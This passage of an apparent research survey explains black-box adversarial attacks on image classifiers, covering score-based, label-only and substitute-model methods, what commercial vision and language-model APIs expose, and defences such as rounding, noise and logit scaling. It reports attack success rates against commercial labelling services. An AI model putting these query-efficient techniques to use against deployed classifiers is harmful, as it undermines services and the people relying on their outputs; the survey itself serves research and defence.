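Other attacks keep a population of candidates instead of a single current image. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) credits two early attacks with establishing this approach. The One Pixel Attack searches for the positions and values of a few pixels, and GenAttack evolves changes to the image with a genetic algorithm. These attacks use the score as each candidate's fitness. *MoCo-EA* (2026), for example, ranks successful candidates first, then the rest by the model's confidence in the true label, from lowest to highest. It carries the best into the next generation and combines candidates to produce new ones.

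Population-based optimisers use many queries because they query the model once for every candidate. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven of them with 500 candidates per generation. One generation therefore used more queries than Square Attack uses on average per image against Inception-v3. Even with an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.1, the best result on their CIFAR-10 network was 81.8%, from a genetic algorithm. They left all the optimisers at their default settings, so tuning might improve this figure.

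Zarzecki and Arabas also attacked the same images repeatedly with a greedy search, using different random seeds. The runs found different successful changes, often in different parts of the picture. This helps explain why simple searches succeed, since there are many adversarial examples to find and an attacker doesn't need the best one.

Combinatorial attacks search only among changes of +ε and −ε. The Parsimonious attack divides the image into coarse tiles, flips the sign of a tile when that helps, and repeats the search on a finer grid. It averaged 722 queries on Inception-v3. Square Attack also uses +ε and −ε but drops the fixed grid.

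The shape of the changes seems to matter more than the sophistication of the search. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tested a method that uses Square Attack's patches but moves ten candidates towards a common point weighted by their scores. On the hardest of three ImageNet networks, this method failed on 1.2% of images and averaged 227 queries, while Square Attack failed on 0.3% and averaged 197.

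A more recent attack, RIBA, learns which changes to propose. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, the attacker trains a small network to predict the score of a change, then uses its predictions to improve the next proposal without querying the target. On a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255, RIBA averaged 107 queries, compared with 147 for Square Attack and 233 for SimBA. Unlike an acceptance rule, RIBA depends on the size of the scores. When the attacker trained on differences between probabilities instead of log-probabilities, the average rose to 579 queries.

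The same paper compares the attacks on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of tiles. Square Attack's median was 102 queries, compared with 31 on Inception-v3, and the paper attributes the increase to the attack's starting stripes, which were designed for convolutional networks. The average barely changed, at 204 and 221, so the attack seems to lose its quick successes on the transformer without becoming harder overall. RIBA had a lower median than Square Attack on the transformer, 79, but a higher average, 311.

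### Choosing a target during the attack

SimBA lowers the probability of the correct class, regardless of which other class gains. Suppose the photograph has logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for fox. Raising the fox logit to 2.0 lowers the probability of cat from 0.798 to 0.736, while raising the dog logit to 2.8 lowers it only to 0.751. The fox change is better by SimBA's score, but it leaves cat's margin over dog at 1.5, whereas the dog change reduces it to 1.2.

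Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this wasted effort class drift. To avoid it, they run the ordinary attack for a few iterations, then switch to a targeted attack aimed at whichever wrong class has the highest probability at that point. After the switch, the attacker keeps a change only if it raises the probability of that class. Moving the switch anywhere between iteration 5 and iteration 500 does not significantly change the results.

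They tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 iterations, each of which can take SimBA two queries. On ResNet-50, SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70%, and Square Attack's rose from 81% to 94% when it used the probability of the correct class instead of the margin. SimBA gained only six points on ViT-B/16 and one on VGG-16. Choosing a wrong class at random reduced SimBA's success rate to 14% on ResNet-50. Choosing the second most likely class on the original image worked almost as well as choosing the class later.

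With its usual margin loss, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without the switch, because the margin already compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class at every query. The logarithms of the probabilities give the same margin as the logits, so the method's advantage is smaller than Tariolle and Yger suggest when they argue that it remains useful because the margin requires logits. The switch also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks, where the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed.

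### Strokes in place of faint noise

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) limits the area of the change instead of its strength. The attacker paints over parts of the picture with thin, coloured rectangles that can look like scratches. In most of the untargeted tests, the rectangles are 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide.

The attacker first draws 25 random strokes, queries the image with each one added separately, and keeps the stroke that gives the correct class the lowest probability. The attacker repeats this until the strokes cover an average of 1% or 2% of the image area across the batch, or about 21 strokes on a 224-by-224-pixel image. A second stage then corrects earlier choices, which SimBA cannot do. The attacker removes one stroke at a time and tries 25 replacements, accepting only those that lower the probability further. In a test with slightly shorter strokes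 and the 1% setting, the second stage raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6%.

With the 2% setting and a limit of 10,000 queries, STROKE fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of 500 images, using 796 queries on average with each failure counted as 10,000. Gupta and colleagues reran two earlier patch attacks on the same hardware. IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches, succeeded on 95.8% of images with 839 queries, and Patch-RS, which searches for a single patch, succeeded on 92.4% with 1,557. STROKE had a larger advantage in computing time, taking 0.22 seconds per image against 22.53 for IMPACT. The area limit applies to the batch average, so individual images can exceed it. STROKE's targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 43.0% of the time, below the 57.8% reported for IMPACT.

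### Searching inside an image generator

Chen, Cheng and colleagues use the same acceptance rules, but their attack changes an image generator's latent, its internal representation of the image, instead of the pixels. The generator is a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through a series of denoising steps. They run the last five of 20 steps backwards to get a partly noised latent of the original photograph, then denoise it again. Before the first of these five denoising steps and after each one, the attacker changes the latent by at most 0.1 per coordinate, using up to 60 or 120 queries each time, for a total of up to 360 or 720 per image.

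SimBA and Square Attack keep a change if it raises the score, which is the log-probability of the wrong class that currently ranks highest. The attacker therefore selects a target again at every query, whereas Tariolle and Yger commit to one. The generator then smooths each change so that the picture looks more natural.

SimBA did far worse than Square Attack in this setting. With 720 queries per image, it left the eleven classifiers with an average accuracy of 70.8%. It changes one coordinate at a time and can try only about 80 directions with 120 queries before the next denoising step.

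Chen, Cheng and colleagues found two ways to strengthen the attack by guiding the generator. One steers each denoising step towards the current runner-up class, using one extra query per step. This reduced accuracy under the best attack from 12.1% to 6.1%, but the images looked less natural by a standard statistical measure. The other searches for a small change to the text representation that guides the generator. With 60 queries per latent search, it reduced accuracy under SimBA from 79.6% to 55.0% and hardly affected image quality, but it used up to 61 more queries per step. Doubling the queries for SimBA's latent search instead used a similar total number of queries but reduced accuracy only to 70.8%.

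### If the score were only a label

If the model returned only a label, the attacker could give an image a score of 1 when the label was correct and 0 when it was not. Every image that the model still classified correctly would then have the same score.

| Method | Score it compares | Effect of having only a label |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Probability of the correct class | The attacker discards every direction unless a single step changes the label |
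| Square Attack | Margin | The stripes stay in place, and the attacker tests one square at a time on top of them |
| Opportunistic Target Selection | Probability of the correct class, then of the chosen class | The attacker cannot see which wrong class ranks highest |
| STROKE | Lowest probability of the correct class among 25 candidates | The first of each 25 strokes stays, whatever its effect, and later replacements all tie |
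| Random search in a diffusion latent | Log-probability of the runner-up | Every change ties, so the generator rebuilds roughly the original picture |

In the two-pixel example, SimBA would query (0.68, 0.20), (0.52, 0.20), (0.60, 0.28) and (0.60, 0.12). The classifier would return A each time, so the attacker would run out of directions without moving. The second and third images each contain half of the successful change, but the attacker can't tell this from the label.

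Accepting ties would not help. The attacker would keep the first change in each direction, reach (0.68, 0.28), and still get A. On a real image, this amounts to adding random noise. Square Attack would lose less on a network such as VGG-16, where the starting stripes often succeed at once and the attacker can confirm this from the label alone. When the first guess fails, the attacker needs either a score or a starting image that the model already misclassifies. With such an image, the attacker can use labels alone to find how far to move it back towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

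## Attacking with the label alone

The attacks described so far don't work as designed when a service returns only the predicted class. Attackers can still build adversarial examples, because labels also carry information about the model, mostly near the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Label-only attacks therefore start by finding a point near the boundary and make most of their queries there.

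### What a label leaves out

Without scores, the four queries used to estimate the gradient in the two-pixel example would all return A, so the estimate would be zero. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the set of images where the margin is zero.

With K possible classes, one label carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two classes, 3.3 for ten and about 10 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A single 32-bit score can carry up to 32 bits, and some services return one for every class. A label carries the maximum only when all K answers are equally likely beforehand. If the attacker is already 99% sure of answer A and the only alternative is B, the label carries 0.08 bits on average. Close to the original image, the attacker can usually be even more certain of the answer.

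The number of bits is only part of the explanation, since SimBA and Square Attack also use just one bit per query, whether the score fell. That bit is informative anywhere, whereas a label shows only which side of the boundary an image is on.

Ilyas and colleagues found that a single step along a gradient with about 60% of its signs correct is often enough to fool Inception-v3. If the signs for the model's 268,203 input numbers were independent fair coin tosses, matching 60% of them would take at least 1 − H(0.4) = 0.029 bits per sign, where H(0.4) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. At one bit per yes-or-no query, the attack would need at least roughly 7,800 queries. Real gradients are more regular, and attackers who exploit this need far fewer.

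### Finding the boundary and its direction

A label-only attack usually begins with an image that the model already gives a label the attacker wants, however different the image is from the original. This might be random noise in an untargeted attack, or a photograph of the target class in a targeted one. The attacker queries the midpoint of the line between this image and the original, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. This bisection locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length in ten queries.

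Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example starts from (0.2, 0.6), which the classifier labels B. The first two midpoints, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3), are also B. The third, (0.55, 0.25), is A, and the fourth, (0.525, 0.275), is B. This fourth point is an adversarial example that changes no pixel by more than 0.075. The smallest possible maximum change is 0.067.

This image is close to the boundary, so the same four changes that revealed nothing at the original now produce different labels.

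| Change | Label near (0.6, 0.2) | Label near (0.525, 0.275) |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel + 0.05 | A | A |
| First pixel − 0.05 | A | B |
| Second pixel + 0.05 | A | B |
| Second pixel − 0.05 | A | A |

To combine the answers, the attacker adds the directions that led to B and subtracts those that led to A:

ĝ = (1/m) Σ_k s_k u_k

Here u_k is one of m probe directions, and s_k is +1 if the model misclassifies the image when it is moved in that direction and −1 otherwise. The four probes give a direction proportional to (−1, 1). Adding four diagonal probes of the same length changes it to about (−1, 2.4), which is close to (−1, 2), the direction of the shortest path across the boundary.

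Knowing only the signs of the slopes costs less than one might expect. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate the accuracy of an estimate from q directions at right angles to one another, for an image with d input numbers. The expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

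[1 + (2/π)(q − 1)] / d

Exact slopes along the same directions would give a squared cosine of q/d. For large q, signs give 2/π of that, or about 64%, and an attacker can make up the difference with about 57% more directions. This assumes that the boundary is nearly flat and that the attacker's current point is on it. Much of the extra querying that labels require goes to finding the boundary and returning to it after each step.

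### From random walks to ray search

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a random search that uses distance from the original image as its score and doesn't estimate a direction. The attacker starts from a misclassified image and combines small random steps around the original with small steps towards it, keeping a step only if the model still assigns a wrong label. Xu and colleagues say the attack needs many queries because it relies on random sampling and doesn't use information from earlier queries.

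HopSkipJump, published in 2020, adds the estimate of direction. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Bisect between the current misclassified image and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Query random points around the boundary image and combine their labels into a direction.
3. Step in that direction, further into the misclassified region, and return to the first part.

The second bisection follows a different line and usually reaches the boundary closer to the original. In the two-pixel example, a step of 0.05 along (−1, 2.4) reduces the L2 distance to the boundary from 0.094 to 0.091, and the minimum is 0.089. QEBA, a later version, uses fewer queries by restricting the random points to a smaller set of patterns, such as smooth, low-frequency ones.

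Ray-search methods search over directions from the original image. For any direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the image to the boundary along θ. The attacker can measure this distance using only labels and minimise it much as they would a score. But each value of g requires a bisection, so estimating its gradient by finite differences takes many queries.

Sign-OPT replaces most of these bisections with single queries. The attacker knows g(θ) for the current direction, turns slightly to θ + εu, and queries the model on the image at distance g(θ) in the new direction. If the model misclassifies the image, the boundary is closer in that direction; otherwise it is farther away. Sign-OPT typically combines 200 of these results into one gradient estimate. By the formula above, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient would be about 0.02 for an image of Inception-v3's input size. This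 is low, but NES succeeds with a cosine of about 0.01.

RayS is designed for L∞ budgets and considers only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. The attacker starts with all the signs positive and finds the distance to the boundary. The attacker then flips the signs in each half of the image in turn, then each quarter and each eighth, keeping a flip only if it brings the boundary closer. In the two-pixel example, the boundary is 0.2 away along (+1, +1). Flipping the first sign reduces this to 0.067, the smallest possible L∞ distance. Flipping the second sign as well would lead away from the boundary, so the attacker rejects that flip.

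RayS uses many of its queries to measure distances precisely. A successor, ADBA, compares two flips by testing both at the best distance found so far. If only one fools the model, the attacker keeps that one. If both do, the attacker reduces the distance until one fails, then keeps the other.

### Rebuilding a score from labels

In a 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker instead makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and uses the share that receive the target label as a proxy score. In the two-pixel example, with noise of up to 0.1 in either direction on each pixel, 6% of the copies of the original image receive label B. The share rises to 37.5% where the margin is 0.05, and to 50% at the boundary. The attacker can then treat this share as a probability and estimate its gradient with NES.

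The proxy is useful only near the boundary, because elsewhere every copy receives the same label. The attacker therefore starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the target label.

The main drawback is sampling error. Near the boundary, a share estimated from 50 copies has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and reducing this to one point takes 2,500 copies. If each of the 50 evaluations in an NES step uses 50 copies, a single step takes 2,500 queries, which helps explain why the attack needed a median of 2.7 million. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT also average out errors, but they use each query to test a new direction instead of refining one number.

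### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduces DPAttack, which starts from a better direction than ADBA. It divides the original image into small blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then generates noise with the same mix of frequencies and uses only the signs of that noise as the starting direction, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.354 in ADBA's starting direction.

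DPAttack also changes how the search divides the image. RayS and ADBA cut it into fixed halves and quarters, which can break up useful patterns in the starting noise. DPAttack keeps each run of identical signs together, which reduces about 150,000 signs to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs, depending on the block size. On a vision transformer with a limit of 500 queries, the two changes together raised the success rate from 75.5% to 85.5%, while either one alone left it at 75.5%.

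The table shows success rates on 200 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target and an L∞ budget of 0.05.

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the highest limit, DPAttack averaged 180 queries, ADBA 249 and RayS 522. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of the images.

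Results like these are close to those of attacks that use scores. With a limit of 1,000 queries, DPAttack averaged 131 queries on the images where it succeeded. Square Attack averaged 134 in a test by Javeri and colleagues with the same architecture, budget and limit. It averaged 73 in an earlier test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, so results for the same attack can differ between papers by a factor of about two. The evidence still suggests that hiding an ordinary ImageNet classifier's scores gives it little protection against untargeted attacks with this budget.

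DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 100% of images on Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent, using an average of 19 or 20 queries on each service. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%. DPAttack uses about 15 queries to choose a block size for a standard model, so most successful attacks needed very little searching after that.

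Other models are harder to fool. On a large CLIP model, which matches pictures to text descriptions, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of images within 1,000 queries. With a limit of 15,000 queries, it succeeded on 98% and used 1,022 queries on average. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, it succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries, slightly more than ADBA's 45.0%.

Having only labels also hinders an attacker more when the L2 budget is small or the goal is a particular class. Xu and colleagues designed ARS-OPT to speed up Sign-OPT with momentum, which uses the direction of earlier steps to choose where to estimate the next gradient. A variant, ARS-OPT-S, also limits the random directions to coarse patterns of 56 by 56 pixels. The table shows the average L2 norm of the change to the image after a given number of queries to Inception-v4.

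| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |

In the untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, momentum alone brought no lasting benefit, and the coarse patterns mattered more. On a Swin Transformer, it reduced the norm after 10,000 queries from 9.9 to 7.2. SimBA, which used scores, reached an average norm of 3.98 on ResNet-50 with 1,665 queries. ARS-OPT-S needed about six times as many queries to reach a similar norm, although on a different network with larger images.

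Some recent work focuses on computing time. DACES, the attack in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026), took an average of 25 seconds on ImageNet, while CGBA, an earlier label-only attack, took 75. Computing time can matter as much as the number of queries when the model runs on the attacker's own hardware.

### Scores and labels on the same models

Comparisons between papers are rough because the networks, images and budgets differ. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks under the same limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 in L∞ or 3 in L2.

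The BlackboxBench leaderboard lists the results for CIFAR-10. For each setting, the table shows the attack on ResNet-50 that used the fewest queries on average, excluding attacks that use a substitute model. PPBA is a random search similar to Square Attack, and Sign Flip is a label-only random search. Triangle Attack uses the geometry of triangles to move closer to the original image without estimating a gradient.

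| Setting | Best with scores | Best with labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, L∞ | PPBA, 65 queries | Sign Flip, 203 | 3.1 |
| Untargeted, L2 | PPBA, 323 | Triangle Attack, 487 | 1.5 |
| Targeted, L∞ | PPBA, 490 | RayS, 1,982 | 4.0 |
| Targeted, L2 | PPBA, 2,076 | Triangle Attack, 4,268 | 2.1 |

The two attacks had almost the same success rate within each setting, between 99% and 100% in the first three and about 92% in the last. Ilyas and colleagues' 2018 results implied a ratio of more than 200 for targeted L∞ attacks. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than the photographs they used, which makes the search easier, but better methods must account for much of the improvement. On the same CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump averaged 1,906 queries in untargeted L∞ attacks, more than nine times as many as Sign Flip. Boundary Attack met the L2 budget on only 5% of images.

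The difference is larger on easy images than in the averages. In untargeted L∞ attacks, PPBA needed a median of 16 queries and Sign Flip needed 120. A label-only attacker has to find the boundary before making progress, even when the boundary is close.

The results for adversarially trained networks are harder to trust. On one of these networks, RayS succeeded on 79% of images under an L∞ budget, while Square Attack succeeded on 53%. Yet an attacker with scores could ignore them and run RayS, so access to scores should not lower the success rate. In the DPAttack experiments, which had a lower query limit, RayS succeeded on only 20.5% of images on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Differences in set-up or in how successes were counted may explain why RayS beat Square Attack, so the leaderboard is a better guide to how much attackers lose by seeing only labels on ordinary networks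 than on adversarially trained ones.

### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker can also train a substitute model, use its logits and gradients to build adversarial examples, and submit them to the target. This works if the examples transfer, that is, if they also fool the target. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) traces practical black-box attacks to a 2016 method by Papernot and colleagues, which trains the substitute on labels from the target. An attacker with suitable training data, or an existing model for the same task, doesn't even need these labels. Substitutes are therefore the main option when the attacker can't see the target's output. They are also a natural baseline, and Coqueret and colleagues compared their electromagnetic attack with one.

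Transfer can work well. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of transfer techniques in untargeted attacks on 17 ImageNet networks, and the best pair fooled them 78.5% of the time on average. This pair used five substitutes at once, all of which were among the 17 targets, so the average for unfamiliar models would probably be lower.

The success rate depends heavily on how well the substitute matches the target, which the attacker may be unable to check. In one set of CIFAR-10 results on the BlackboxBench leaderboard, a basic gradient attack on a ResNet-50 substitute fooled ResNeXt-29 on 37.9% of images but PyramidNet272 on only 4.9%. The strongest technique raised these figures to 98.9% and 64.4%. It fooled WRN-28-10 on 98.0% of images, but an adversarially trained network with the same architecture on only 5.1%.

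Architecture is a poor basis for choosing a substitute. Zheng and colleagues found high transfer between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. The similarity of the adversarial changes that two models produce predicted transfer better, but an attacker cannot measure it without access to the target. Targeted examples transferred much less well than untargeted ones, even with a larger perturbation budget.

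Published success rates may also be too optimistic. *TransferBench*, a benchmark from 2025, tested attacks that combine several substitutes in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It found that earlier evaluations had favoured easy cases and that the methods did not carry over to harder ones, including robust targets. Refining these attacks with queries to the target brought little or no benefit.

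Queries can be more useful when the attacker uses them to decide how far to trust the substitute at each step. In PARS-OPT, a variant of ARS-OPT, the attacker calculates a gradient on the substitute and tests it on the target along with random directions. If the boundary distance barely changes in the gradient's direction, the substitute has little influence on the step. In untargeted attacks on a CLIP model with 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, and PARS-OPT with two substitutes on 78.8%. But in targeted attacks on Inception-v4, adding two substitutes to ARS-OPT-S increased the average norm after 20,000 queries from 7.4 to 8.3.

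A good substitute model can make up for missing scores. CISA, a label-only attack that uses one, averaged 256 queries in the untargeted L2 test on CIFAR-10, fewer than any score-based attack in the table above. Substitutes also help score-based attacks. MCG, which combines scores with a substitute, had a median of one query in the untargeted L∞ test, so at least half of its successful attacks needed only the first image it submitted.

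### When an attacker needs scores

ZOO, SimBA and Square Attack need scores, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label and can make a few hundred queries can often fool a classifier with labels alone. Scores reduce the number of queries by a small factor, and may hardly reduce it at all on large photographs with an L∞ budget of 0.05.

An attacker needs scores when the query limit is high enough for a score-based attack but too low for a label-only one. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier above blocks an account after 1,000 queries. A targeted L∞ attack with scores needs a median of 267 queries, so it would usually finish before the block. RayS, which uses only labels, needs a median of 1,254, so more than half of its attacks would fail. Attackers also need scores if they want a very small L2 change to a large photograph and can't make several thousand queries.

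Attackers who must measure the scores physically benefit only if the measurements take less effort than the queries they save. If a label-only attack needs three times as many queries, measuring the scores for one query must take less effort than making two more queries, before counting any time spent preparing the equipment. An attacker who holds the device may be able to query it freely, which makes the label-only attack easier and this condition harder to meet.

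## Scores that are withheld, rounded or distorted

Exact scores let an attack succeed with fewer queries, but a model's operator can withhold them, round them or replace them with deliberately wrong ones. Before running an attack such as ZOO or Square Attack, the attacker has to find out whether the available scores can guide the search.

### What deployed systems return

Large image-labelling services still give scores freely. Amazon Rekognition reports a confidence with every label. In the example in AWS's *DetectLabels* documentation, a photograph receives "lighthouse" at 98.4629%, "rock" at 79.2097% and "sea" at 75.061%. The figures don't sum to 100% because several labels can be right at once. By default the service leaves out labels below 55%, but the caller can lower this threshold to zero and receive up to 1,000 labels, so the default doesn't stop an attacker. According to AWS, classifiers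 that customers train themselves also return a confidence for each label.

Google Cloud lists label detection among the Vision functions that return annotations. Each annotation has a score between 0 and 1, according to the *score property* page of the googleapis package documentation. Callers can limit the number of results with the maxResults setting.

Language models are also classifiers, since at each step they compute a logit for every token (word fragment) in their vocabulary. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the resulting probabilities (logprobs), which give the same margins as the logits. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for the 20 most likely tokens works on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano.

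Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are less likely to return logprobs. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference says that support for settings differs between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In March 2026 a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted the usual error for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." But in January the user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* had received logprobs with reasoning switched off, although the list was empty when they required the answer to follow a fixed format.

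A score may be missing because an interface doesn't support it yet, rather than as a security measure. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin described an error from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and was told that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not support logprobs yet.

Embedded devices usually reveal the least. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, note that many of them expose only the predicted label, a control decision or no explicit probabilities. An action can carry even less information than a label. For example, if a door opens for any of 20 employees, an attacker learns only whether the camera recognised one of them, not which one.

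### What legitimate users lose

An operator could remove every score, but customers use them. A company that sorts documents automatically might send the uncertain ones to a person, which it can't do with labels alone. The user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted logprobs as a cheap measure of confidence in classification labels. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user who had lost them asked for other ways to score confidence.

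Distorted scores can do more harm than missing ones, because a customer may trust them. *Random Logit Scaling* gives the examples of systems that detect unfamiliar inputs by the small gap between the two highest scores, and medical applications that need to act only on confident predictions.

### Top-k output

Returning only the k highest scores mainly hinders targeted attacks, because the target class is usually missing from the list at first. Ilyas and colleagues solved this in 2018 by starting from a picture of the target class, so that the class is already on the list. The attacker blends this picture towards the original for as long as the target class stays in the top k. When the class is about to drop out, the attacker uses NES to raise its score, then resumes blending. A larger k makes this easier because the target class can rank lower and still be on the list.

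If a softmax classifier applied a confidence threshold and reported only classes above 55%, it would return at most one class, and an empty list if none qualified. An untargeted attacker could still infer from an empty list that the confidence had fallen below 55%. When two classes share nearly all the probability, the attacker sees no scores only while the margin is between about 0.2 and −0.2, and one large change can cross that gap.

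### Rounding

Suppose a service rounds its scores to multiples of D, and the attacker probes one pixel value with a symmetric difference. If the score has slope g, the two queries produce true scores that differ by 2h|g|. Two numbers at least D apart always round to different values, while numbers closer together may round to the same one. A change is therefore certain to be visible only if

2h|g| ≥ D

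With D = 0.01 and a slope of 0.02, h must be at least 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range. That is five times the common perturbation budget of 0.05, and a slope measured over such a distance may be a poor estimate of the function's slope near the image.

In an ordinary image file, the step h must also be a whole number of levels, each 1/255 of the pixel range. The table shows the step needed for a slope of 0.02.

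| Rounding step D | A score of 98.4629% becomes | Smallest h | Levels in an 8-bit image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.984629 | 0.000025 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.985 | 0.025 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Impossible |

Real slopes can be much smaller. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) measured how much a class's probability changed between two probes in random directions. The median change was 3 × 10⁻⁸ on a CIFAR-10 network and 4 × 10⁻⁹ on Inception-v3. Rounding to six decimal places, as in Amazon's example, would hide most such changes. The average on the CIFAR-10 network was much higher, at 0.0002, so a small share of the probes must have produced most of the change.

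Changes below the guaranteed size still sometimes show up in the rounded score. If the true score is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding thresholds, the chance of seeing the change is 2h|g|/D, which is 20% in the example with h = 0.05. When the change shows up, the attacker measures a slope of 0.1, five times too large. Otherwise the attacker measures zero, so the average over many positions is still the true slope of 0.02. Repeating one query doesn't help, because the same image always gets the same rounded score. The attacker has to vary the rest of the image, as methods with random directions already do.

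Changing many pixels at once also makes the difference larger. If 100 pixel values each have a slope of 0.02 and the attacker shifts them all with random signs, the score typically changes ten times as much as it does for one pixel. An h of 0.025 is then usually enough to change the score by about one rounding step. Aithal and Li concluded that quantisation, storing numbers in so few bits that they take only a few distinct values, is not an effective defence.

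Many small chips quantise the logits themselves. If a chip stores logits between −16 and 16 in 8 bits, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart. The margin is one rounded logit minus another, and both roundings can hide part of a change, so the margin has to change by 0.25 before an attacker is certain to see it. For a slope of 1, this requires an h of 0.125, or 32 levels of an 8-bit image. This rounding most hinders attacks that shift one pixel slightly, like ZOO. Large patches can still produce measurable differences in the logits.

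Attackers can avoid being misled by their own rounding of the image. The benchmark *RoBIC* (2021) compared rounding the adversarial image once, at the end, with rounding it after every iteration. Rounding after every iteration worked better for black-box attacks, probably because the attacker then chooses each step using an image that a file can store.

### Noise and reversed slopes

A service can also return inaccurate scores, most simply by adding random noise. On Aithal and Li's CIFAR-10 network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 had almost no effect on accuracy. But it makes the difference between two readings uncertain by about 0.014, which is 70 times the average change of 0.0002 the attacker is trying to measure. Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise only in proportion to the square root of their number, so the attacker must repeat each query about 5,000 times to make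 the noise as small as the change. Aithal and Li's formula for the extra queries also gives a factor of 5,000.

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reported that adding noise to a model's outputs considerably reduced the success of ZOO, even when the attacker averaged repeated answers and ran twice as many iterations. But an attacker with full access to the model could overcome the noise by averaging a few samples.

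But noise this small mainly stops attacks that take tiny steps. Attackers can choose bigger steps, and a change of 0.1 in the score stands out clearly from the noise. *Random Logit Scaling* includes tests of a later defence by Aithal and Li, which adds noise to the logits. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack still succeeded on 87.8% of ImageNet photographs and NES on 78.4%. The noise also changed some labels and lowered accuracy by 2.2%.

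Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, alters the scores without randomness. It divides the range of margins into intervals, 6 units long by default, and reverses the order of the values inside each one. A true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2, so the reported margin rises when the attacker lowers the true one. An attacker who knows this can look for higher reported margins instead of lower ones. In tests by Fu and colleagues on the ImageNet network RegNet-Y, this change raised Square Attack's success rate from 20.1% to 82.5%.

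AAA's designers therefore offered a second version, in which the displayed margin follows a sine-like curve that rises and falls. Two papers from 2026 attacked it in almost the same way, by switching between lowering and raising the displayed margin whenever progress stops. On RegNet-Y, Fu and colleagues raised the success rate from 38.3% to 58.5%. *Random Logit Scaling* calls its variant the Pendulum attack, which raised the rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks still took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 without AAA.

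### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor m, with a new m drawn for every query. The scaling preserves the order of the classes, and therefore the label and the accuracy, but it multiplies the margin by m. In the cat example, the true margin is 1.5, so the attacker sees 0.75 when m = 0.5. If the next change lowers the true margin to 1.2 but m is 2, the attacker sees 2.4 and rejects a change that helped.

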